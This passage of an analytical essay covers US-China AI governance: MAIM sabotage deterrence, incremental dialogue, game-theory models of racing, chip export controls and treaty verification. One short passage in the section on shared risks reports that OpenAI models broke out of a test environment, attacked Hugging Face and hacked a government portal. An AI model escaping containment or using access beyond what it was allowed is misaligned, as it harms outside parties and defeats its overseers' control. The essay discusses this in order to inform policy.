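2. States will not wait to find out which. They will disable the project first.
3. They have the means to do it. An agent inside a laboratory could corrupt a training run, hackers could attack a data centre's power or cooling, and missiles could destroy the building if all else failed.
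4. Each government expects the others to act this way, so a bid for dominance is likely to fail, and each has reason not to try.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that the nuclear age also began with one country's pursuit of a monopoly, before states accepted that a bid to dominate everyone might provoke a pre-emptive attack. They oppose an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence because they expect it to lead to extreme escalation. Their position differs from Trump's, since a country that accepted MAIM would give up on winning outright.

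The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, because there a state threatens to retaliate for an obvious attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack a research project before that project has harmed anyone. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, may be a closer precedent. It delayed Iran's programme without ending it, and Iran later installed more centrifuges.

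The threat can also deter governments only if they know what would trigger it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI systems that take over AI research and improve themselves rapidly. But by Amodei's account AI already helps to build its successors, and there is no obvious point at which a useful research assistant becomes a threatening project. If Beijing and Washington drew the line in different places, an American laboratory could cross China's line without knowing it.

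Poor visibility makes this worse. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to make a breakthrough in AI self-improvement. Spies might learn more, though perhaps too late. A state might overestimate its rival's progress and attack a harmless project, or underestimate it and not attack at all.

The third problem is that MAIM relies on cyberattacks and physical attacks that could set off a wider military conflict, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable. Laboratories have good reason to become harder to sabotage, because the same security keeps criminals from stealing their models.

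*Superintelligence Strategy* at least partly answers all three. It recommends that states distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones and make the steps of escalation clear in advance. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections instead of depending on spies. The paper also recommends developing better cyberattacks, to make missiles less necessary, and building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

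These measures would help, but several need the other side's cooperation. If two governments agreed on which projects were unacceptable and let inspectors check, they would have most of an arms control agreement, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it. MAIM still has the verification problem, even though it needs no ratification or world agency.

### Risks that the winner would share

Trump's claim that winning would help to address the risks makes sense for some of them. For example, a country with the best AI could probably defend itself better against foreign hackers. Supporters of an agreement reply that winning would not help with loss of control, because the leader's own systems are the most likely to escape. Evidence from 2026 supports this reply. The United States leads in AI, and models from an American company, OpenAI, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.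 Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government portal.

*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Altman telling the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Kratsios answered that such worries were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". Trump has gone further and called the danger a hoax. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely a disaster is. Someone who puts the chance near zero has little reason to accept any reduction in America's lead, but would find it hard to see the point of that lead if they put the chance at 10%.

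The sceptic's objection holds even if the danger is real, because two governments can fear the same disaster and each still hope that the other will be the one to slow down. That is one reason Amodei suggested to the Security Council that states begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Inspectors would struggle to verify the ban, but a state that kept it while others cheated would give up very little, since the 1972 convention already forbids the weapons.

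## The case for starting with non-binding steps and scientific work

Like Amodei, many American specialists on China want to begin with something narrow, and accept that a treaty on advanced AI is out of reach for now. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) think the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss. The hope is that modest work now will make a treaty easier to write later, or at least make the race safer if no treaty ever comes.

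### From shared facts to formal obligations

No single proponent makes the whole argument, but together their proposals form a sequence. Governments would first agree on facts, then on terms. They would then practise procedures and make narrow commitments, and turn these into formal obligations when a crisis or a change of government made that possible.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, makes the most modest proposal. Before the September summit, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, she said that a formal agreement might be "near impossible", but that Trump and Xi only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Even this acknowledgement would help, because officials cannot easily work on a danger that their own president has called a hoax.

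Laboratories can provide firmer evidence about AI risks than political leaders can. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed that the American and Chinese governments start with how to test models for extreme risks. They could discuss, for example, how to organise "red teams", which look for a model's flaws by trying to make it misbehave. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. The Chinese government can dismiss an American company's warnings about AI more easily than the same findings from a laboratory in Shanghai.

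The September summit showed why the two sides also need shared terms. In the government summaries quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), the Americans announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese wrote only about AI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but MIRI uses the word only for AI far smarter than humans. A treaty banning superintelligence would therefore mean something very different to the administration than to MIRI.

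By 2024, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had held unofficial talks on AI and national security for five years, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The talks produced a glossary of AI terms, which Camp and Bachman (2025) describe as particularly useful for future negotiations. They wrote their report, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

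Officials need to practise procedures that they will use under pressure. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, calls for a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to prevent accidents at sea. They conclude that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed only in 2024. An AI channel that closed during a crisis over Taiwan would be unavailable when both governments most needed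 it.

The US and Chinese governments have made a few narrow commitments, beginning with the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than the 2024 pledge, so a supporter of the stepwise approach could count it as progress.

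Non-binding steps and scientific work won't produce a treaty while President Trump rejects one on principle. But his term ends in January 2029, and a serious accident might change minds sooner. A government that suddenly wanted a treaty would have little time to work out definitions and inspection methods, so it would help if experts had already done it.

Something like this happened on a small scale in 2026. The official talks that began in Geneva in May 2024 had lapsed after one meeting. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) places the turning point in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software. Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue about five weeks later. In September they added the incident channel, which *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl,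 2024) had proposed two years earlier. The alarm over Mythos restarted talks quickly, but it did not lead either government to accept a limit.

### Supporters who want a treaty and supporters who don't

People who favour these steps disagree about where they should lead. Some want them to grow into real restraint. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* proposes a working group that starts with easy exchanges of information and "ratchets up" into technical and political cooperation. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, treats dialogue as a way to explore a slower pace of AI development. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants safety agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

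Singer supports much less than that. He thinks talks between the two countries can lay a foundation for global measures, such as better security at biological laboratories, but he rejects any deal that trades chips for safety and any "grand bargain" that ends the competition. Karman Lucero, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, argued in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* in August 2024 that AI is too broad for any single treaty. He expects several separate agreements, each on a specific risk.

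MacCarthy and Schonander think the exchanges are worth having for their own sake. They propose that specialists from both governments share ways to assess and reduce a short list of risks, including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Neither government would make its own safety measures conditional on the other's. They say the two sides should not aim at a treaty "or even shared norms", although they allow that the two might discuss red lines once there is some trust. They see the 2024 nuclear pledge as a model, because each government had its own reasons to keep humans in control and the two governments negotiated only when and where to say so. The history supports this reading, since Camp and Bachman note that the United States had already made the same commitment in 2022, together with France and the United Kingdom.

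The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, goes further and treats a treaty as the danger to avoid. Its *AI Dialogue with China* supports a crisis channel and voluntary norms but warns that productive talks can "drift into binding constraints". The paper's main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. When Japan withdrew in the 1930s, the other navies had spent years planning around limits their rival no longer accepted.

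R Street fears that technical talks will lead to binding limits, which is the outcome ChinaTalk hopes for. If American officials suspect that a technical exchange is the first stage of a treaty they oppose, they may refuse the exchange. Treaty supporters can reassure them by promising that the talks will stay technical, as MacCarthy and Schonander suggest, but that promise would make it harder to negotiate binding limits later.

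### Why academics have a special part

Academics can discuss concessions that officials cannot make, because what academics say does not commit their governments. If a Chinese diplomat suggested a ceiling on training compute, the Americans would treat it as an offer, and the Chinese government would find it awkward to withdraw. A professor from Beijing can suggest the same ceiling at a workshop and hear the Americans' objections without China having made an offer.

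Scientists also share methods. A computer scientist in Shanghai and another in California can settle some disagreements by running the same test on the same model and comparing results. Scientists can also work out details that leaders at a summit would never reach. Lucero gives the example of an agreement on autonomous weapons, where each side would need to understand how the other's armed forces would carry it out.

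Official talks have lacked this kind of expertise. Singer recalls that in Geneva in 2024 the Americans brought technical experts, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by July 2026 there was a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body. With Bessent leading for the United States, both sides could have plenty of political authority but little technical knowledge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a similar problem inside both governments, where authority and expertise in testing models often lie with different people.

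Unofficial talks can bring the testers together, but so far they have done little of this. Camp and Bachman cite a count of eight unofficial or semi-official US-China dialogues on AI between 2022 and spring 2024, only two specifically about frontier AI. Most participants came from foreign policy or the military. Camp and Bachman want more scientists and company researchers to take part, and they want American national laboratories to host. That would bring work to Sandia National Laboratories, whose Cooperative Monitoring Center worked with American and Russian scientists on arms control in the 1990s. But the shortage of technical people would be a problem whoever hosted the talks.

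Some information is also unsafe for scientists to share. Singer would withhold the methods testers use to extract sensitive information from a model, and specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has to cover the difficult steps, so its questions could be useful to an attacker. Researchers can compare how they organise such a test more freely than they can compare its questions.

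Lucero writes that Chinese experts debate AI policy constantly among themselves, but that few now dare to contradict national policy openly. This makes it hard for Americans to judge whether an agreement reached at a workshop reflects what the Chinese participants think, or whether Beijing would accept it.

*Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) shows both the appeal of unofficial talks and how hard they are to assess. Kelly had served on the National Security Council and Beall had led AI strategy at a Pentagon centre, but they travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 as private experts to discuss how people might lose control of AI. They returned convinced of a basis for structured dialogue and called their trip "quiet preparatory work". Their account does not identify any specific point on which their Chinese counterparts agreed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security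 adviser, values such meetings but argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that they are no substitute for talks between governments.

### The charge that talks replace rules

Someone who wants binding limits soon could object that non-binding steps and scientific work take the place of those limits, partly because talks take time. The United States and China took 27 months to agree to set up a hotline after Ruhl proposed one, and a hotline restricts neither country. Tsinghua University's centre for security studies, CISS, published a commentary calling it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official conversation on AI.

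Delay also makes a later treaty harder to write. MIRI's draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a compute ceiling would have to fall about twelvefold over 27 months to keep blocking the same capability. If Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents is right, governments have a year at most, and a slow series of workshops and pledges would finish far too late.

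Governments can also use talks to look as if they are acting. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that Bessent counted the military pledge among the major achievements of Trump's trip, but that neither side has explained how it will work. Nobody has said publicly what makes a military action "major" or how much a human must do to count as involved. A commander who approved a list of a thousand AI-selected targets in a minute might satisfy the pledge. Lucero, who favours dialogue, wrote in 2024 that both governments wanted the world to see them talking and would continue to pay "lip service" to it.

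The most serious part of the charge is that talks relieve the pressure for rules. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace, and more than twenty countries were calling for binding measures. Trump agreed to the incident channel that month but said he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A president in that position can tell worried voters and allies that he is already dealing with the problem. Companies may also prefer years of discussion about best practice to inspections of their data centres.

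This charge depends on what governments would have done otherwise. Trump would hardly have signed a treaty even if there had been no talks, so the talks probably did little harm in his case. They could do more harm in Europe, where governments that were ready to negotiate might wait to see what Washington and Beijing produce. Scientific work can also add to the pressure on governments, because they would find it harder to ignore a danger that their own researchers had confirmed.

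### What would show who is right

If small steps do prepare the way for a treaty, they should become more specific and demand more of the governments that take them. Officials would agree on which incidents trigger an alert, and experts' definitions would start to appear in official texts. Eventually one government would hold back a model because of a test that both governments had accepted. The talks would also have to continue despite disputes. There is a little evidence that they can, since the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the two still discussed military AI. The hardest test would come after a serious accident, when governments would either take up the prepared drafts or sign another declaration.

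If the critics are right, leaders will reword much the same promise at each summit, and governments that had been willing to negotiate will cite the talks as a reason to wait. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A definition of "major military action" would be modest progress, while another general statement about human control would support the critics' view.

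MacCarthy and Schonander instead expect shared methods to reduce risk without any binding promise, which requires developers to improve their testing even if their rivals do not. Developers have plenty of room to improve. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any model they released over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in a Jewish World Review column. Scientists from abroad could help the other five if they lack good methods, but better methods will not be enough if these developers skip tests or withhold results because a competitor is close behind.

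## Does competition rule out restraint?

A developer that skips a safety test because a competitor is close behind may be acting sensibly in its own interest. If its competitors reason the same way, they all end up releasing untested models. Governments face a similar problem when they decide whether to hold back their AI industries. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are two standard models of this problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Opponents of an AI treaty usually assume something like the prisoner's dilemma and supporters something like the stag hunt, even if they don't use the names.

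### Two games

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to restrain AI development or race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
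| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 for holding back too and 5 for racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 for holding back and 1 for racing. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3.

These numbers don't include the danger that worries MIRI. Suppose that if either country races, it could cause a disaster that hits both, with an expected loss of 3 points each. Subtracting 3 from every outcome except joint restraint produces a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

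| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

The United States now prefers restraint if it is sure that China will hold back (3 against 2). If it expects China to race, it still prefers to race too (−2 against −3). With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the United States thinks China is more likely to hold back than to race. More generally, if the expected loss is L, the United States must put the chance of Chinese restraint at 1/(L − 1) or more, so a loss of 5 would lower the requirement to one in four. A loss below 2 leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, because it is too small to cancel the gain from racing alone.

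Trump would put L near zero, while Scher and colleagues would make it enormous. The calculation also assumes that one country racing alone is as dangerous as two. If a government thought it could race alone and carefully, the first table would apply to it instead.

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) also lists a game called Deadlock, in which the two sides have no shared interest in cooperating. A country that is ahead and sure of winning might prefer a joint race to joint restraint, and then even complete trust between the two sides would not produce a deal. Trump's statements about the American lead fit Deadlock better than they fit either table.

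### When patience is enough

Rivals that meet repeatedly can sometimes keep a deal even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival that cheats today loses the other's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose both countries hold back, and each will race for good once it catches the other cheating. Let d be the weight a government gives to the next period relative to the present one, so that at d = 0.9 a benefit next period counts for 90% as much as the same benefit now. Let k be the number of periods before cheating comes to light.

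A country that keeps the deal gets 3 in every period. A cheat gets 5 for k periods and 1 in every period after that, which works out at a weighted average of 5 − 4dᵏ. The deal holds if keeping it is worth at least as much:

3 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ, or dᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If cheating is detected after one period, d has to be at least 0.5, so even a fairly short-sighted government would comply. If detection takes four periods, the minimum rises to about 0.84, and if it takes twelve, to about 0.94. Faster detection can make up for impatience, which is one reason supporters of a treaty care so much about inspections.

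A government's d also depends on whether it expects the contest to continue. If a government values the next period at 95% of the present one, its d is 0.95, well above what the deal requires when k = 4. But if it also thinks each period carries a 15% chance that someone will gain an unbeatable lead, its d falls to 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, which is too low to sustain the deal.

Even this calculation favours restraint, because it assumes that cheating does not affect the chance of a final lead. If cheating can produce that lead, the cheat may never face a penalty. Let q be the chance that a cheating government gains a permanent lead before the other side finds out, and suppose it then collects 5 forever. The condition becomes dᵏ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5, and once q is above one half, no government is patient enough to keep the agreement. Fearon makes a similar point about civil wars, where a faction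 that takes power can weaken its opponents so badly that they cannot retaliate.

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could control superintelligence. Someone who shares that doubt can oppose racing to build it, even if they expect the winner's lead to be permanent.

### Why a long future makes the terms harder to settle

Fearon mainly argues that choosing the right game to model cooperation covers only part of the problem, because states must agree on one of many possible treaties before they can enforce it. The longer they expect the treaty to last, the easier it is to enforce, but the more each side stands to gain by holding out for better terms.

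He models the negotiation as a war of attrition between two possible deals, each of which favours one side. Each state waits for the other to give in, and neither gets the benefits of cooperation until one does. In one example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest case the model allows, they have a 63% chance of settling within a year. With a discount rate of 2%, Fearon's formula gives a chance of only 18%, and the average wait rises from one year to five. The result is less certain when states can compromise between the two deals, since some models predict quick agreement and others don't.

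The United States and China would each have good reason to hold out for better terms in a compute cap. About 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, and about 15% is in China. A freeze would preserve this five-to-one ratio. Capping both countries at China's current level would require the United States to give up four-fifths of its computing power and China none. Halving both stocks would seem fair to the United States, but would leave it with 37.5% of today's total and China with 7.5%. Fearon also finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the side with the worse terms has more reason to break them.

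The early Cold War suggests how long a state can hold out for better terms. In a memo of June 1955, the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that America's greater potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Some historians conclude that American officials preferred an arms race to any available agreement, which would make the situation Deadlock. Fearon thinks they found the race costly and were waiting for the Soviets to give in first. Trump's remarks about being ahead of China are open to both readings. The difference matters because, if he is holding out, there are some terms he would accept.

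If the dangerous period in AI is short, governments have less to gain from holding out for better terms. If they believed Amodei's warning about swarms of agents within six to twelve months, they would have a reason to accept imperfect terms quickly. But a short period also makes cheating harder to deter, and Fearon expects that when states doubt a deal can be enforced, they will avoid serious bargaining or settle for something vague. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI looks somewhat like a vague deal of this kind, because it has no public definition of a "major" action.

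### Relative gains

A state may also refuse a deal that would make it better off, because the deal would help its rival more. Political scientists call this the relative-gains problem. Suppose a joint slowdown saved the United States and China from accidents but let China close most of the gap in military AI. The United States might be safer this year but face a stronger China in ten years. China could promise not to exploit its new strength, but nobody could enforce that promise.

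Fearon defines the problem strictly because negotiators often push for a bigger share without fearing that their partner will use its share against them. He found little evidence of such fear in trade disputes between the United States and Europe. AI is much more likely to cause it, since the American and Chinese governments both expect AI to matter in war. China also faces the problem when a deal would lock in its disadvantage, as Amodei's plan might.

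### Cutting safety to finish first

So far each country has had only two options, but a laboratory can race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

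How much the teams cut safety depends partly on enmity, e. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table gives the formulas' results for a case with maximum enmity, in which the widest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
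|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Adding more teams to the race usually makes the outcome worse, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by taking risks. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With enmity at 0.5 and skill counting for five times as much as precautions, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

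More surprisingly, the risk in this model is always lowest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that knows it is behind, or that someone is close behind it, has a reason to cut corners. This is awkward for proposals that begin with transparency, including the staged version of MIRI's treaty. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make an agreement harder to reach. Openness also does less harm between milder rivals, and can even lower the risk. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and skill counting as much as precautions, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own skill and 42% if each knows both teams' skill.

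When skills are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A bigger lead lets the leader be more careful, which is roughly Amodei's argument for keeping chips from China. But a policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would not change the leader's safety level.

The model's racers also resemble companies more than countries. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026) found that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would do nothing about the race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google unless it also bound those companies.

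### How big is the American lead?

The United States has much more computing power for AI than China. The five-to-one ratio comes from the panel's figures for the largest known clusters in 2025. These figures leave out secret clusters and understate what Chinese companies can use, because some rent chips in other countries. Investment figures also suggest a US lead. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to Congress by a China specialist at Brookings, compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years with Microsoft's roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone.

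The lead in finished models is much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best models whose weights anyone can download and counts the days since a public closed model first scored as well. On 3 December, the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when its developer, Moonshot, released the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears. But Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so customers could use a Chinese model at that level only 52 days after the first American one.

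Three months is probably on the low side. The research group Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a mid-2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests deserve more weight because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. However, the analysis predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

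Even a ten-month lead would not give the United States the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. To take that long, the country would have to persuade China to slow down too, or accept losing its lead.

The small gap is better news for a deal that both countries join. If a country's rival can catch up within a few months, the country gains less by cheating and the rival can still retaliate. Past releases give little support to the idea that one side will gain a lead the other can't close. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But those releases came before AI could do most AI research, and a laboratory whose models improved themselves might pull away in a way we couldn't predict from these figures.

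### What chip controls do to the race

American export controls are meant to widen the gap. The first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It also wrote a broader AI Diffusion Rule, which the second Trump administration dropped before it was ever enforced.

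The latest controls cover rented computing power. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. They also need one to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt from the restriction on remote computing. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury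 Secretary Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China, therefore also heads one of the bodies that wrote the rule.

Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories in the short run by making large-scale compute hard to get. The laboratories have stayed close anyway, and he suggests several reasons, including more efficient models, smuggled chips, rented computing abroad and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The controls have also pushed China to make its own chips. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but domestic suppliers had nearly 41% of it by 2025, though individual Chinese chips remain well behind Nvidia's best.

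That shift weakens America's position in any later negotiation. In Fearon's model, a state has more bargaining power if it loses less by going without a deal, and a China that makes its own chips would lose less by walking away. The United States may never be able to offer or extract better terms than it can now.

Washington sometimes weighs its lead against other goals. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. A president in true Deadlock would have had less to weigh, but the remark concerned trade relations and is weak evidence that he would bargain over AI safety.

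### Do the two countries want the same thing?

Both payoff tables give China the same preferences as the United States. Chan disputes this. He says Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any cognitive task a person can. On the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), he called them "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Kulacki's *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025) reports that a Chinese expert told a meeting in Tokyo that AGI interests some people in China but does not drive Communist Party policy.

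R. David Edelman, a former White House official on the same podcast, agreed that "race" is an oversimplification. He said that in the United States the idea mostly serves to justify policies with other motives, but he thought it was more "baked into" politics and economics in China. There are other reasons for caution. The expert in Tokyo was one person at a meeting meant to encourage cooperation. Kulacki notes that the big Chinese companies do pursue AGI, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came within months of the best American models, whatever the Chinese government wanted. A government can also change its mind if it thinks its rival is about to win.

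Still, if the difference is real, it would help negotiators. Under a ban on superintelligence, Beijing would give up something it wasn't counting on, so its gain from racing alone might be well below 5. A general cap on chips would be much harder to accept, because factories and hospitals need chips too. American officials who assume that China is racing to build AGI may reject the ban as naive without finding out whether Beijing would accept it.

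## Can states check each other's compliance?

The United States and China could prove that they were keeping an AI agreement by giving each other's inspectors unrestricted access, but states almost never accept such inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often have good reason to refuse, because an inspection thorough enough to expose cheating can also expose secrets that would help the other side in a war.

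### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that could arm in secret and one that monitors it. If the chance of detecting secret arming in a given period is too low, the monitored state gains by cheating. But if monitoring is intrusive enough to make detection very likely, the monitoring state may learn so much that it would rather attack, or build more weapons itself, than keep the deal. A deal can work only if the minimum chance of detection that deters cheating is no higher than the maximum at which the monitoring state would still keep the deal. The minimum rises when a state could build the banned weapon quickly, or when the weapon would greatly change the balance of power. The maximum falls when inspectors have to visit places that hold other secrets.

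In a model where monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying, some deal always leaves both sides better off than an arms race, however strong the temptation to cheat. The monitoring state learns of any cheating at once, so it can respond as quickly as it could without a deal. The prospect of a sudden, decisive lead in AI can ruin cooperation in a repeated game, but it need not rule out an agreement in this model.

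Monitoring has rarely been harmless to the states being monitored. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on them would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were.

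In a more recent case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

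Negotiators have sometimes found ways to check compliance without exposing secrets. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided it could not accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty used more limited inspections and a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Much of the research on AI verification is an attempt to build something similar for data centres.

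The same chips in an AI data centre can do permitted or banned work, much as an aircraft factory can build civilian or military planes. To find out which work the chips are doing, inspectors might have to get close to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model without paying to train it. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

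Military use of data centers makes compliance harder to check. A cloud company may run an army's software in the same building as a chatbot, and inspectors checking one could learn about the other. Even a list of data center addresses is sensitive if rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, as they would under mutual assured AI malfunction. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think the risk of disclosing locations is manageable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

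Companies own most large data centres, so by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspecting them should be less dangerous than inspecting military sites. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly opened reactors and centrifuge plants to close monitoring, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement could also exempt military data centres, but a government that wanted to cheat could then do so there.

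### What inspectors would need to establish

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts. Inspectors would have to establish that declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody was hiding a large data centre. A state could cheat through a gap in any one of these, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest part.

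Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use separate devices, one with network taps that record data passing between machines and the other with sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so using several would provide backup. The design covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, because checking smaller projects would mean intruding on many more people.

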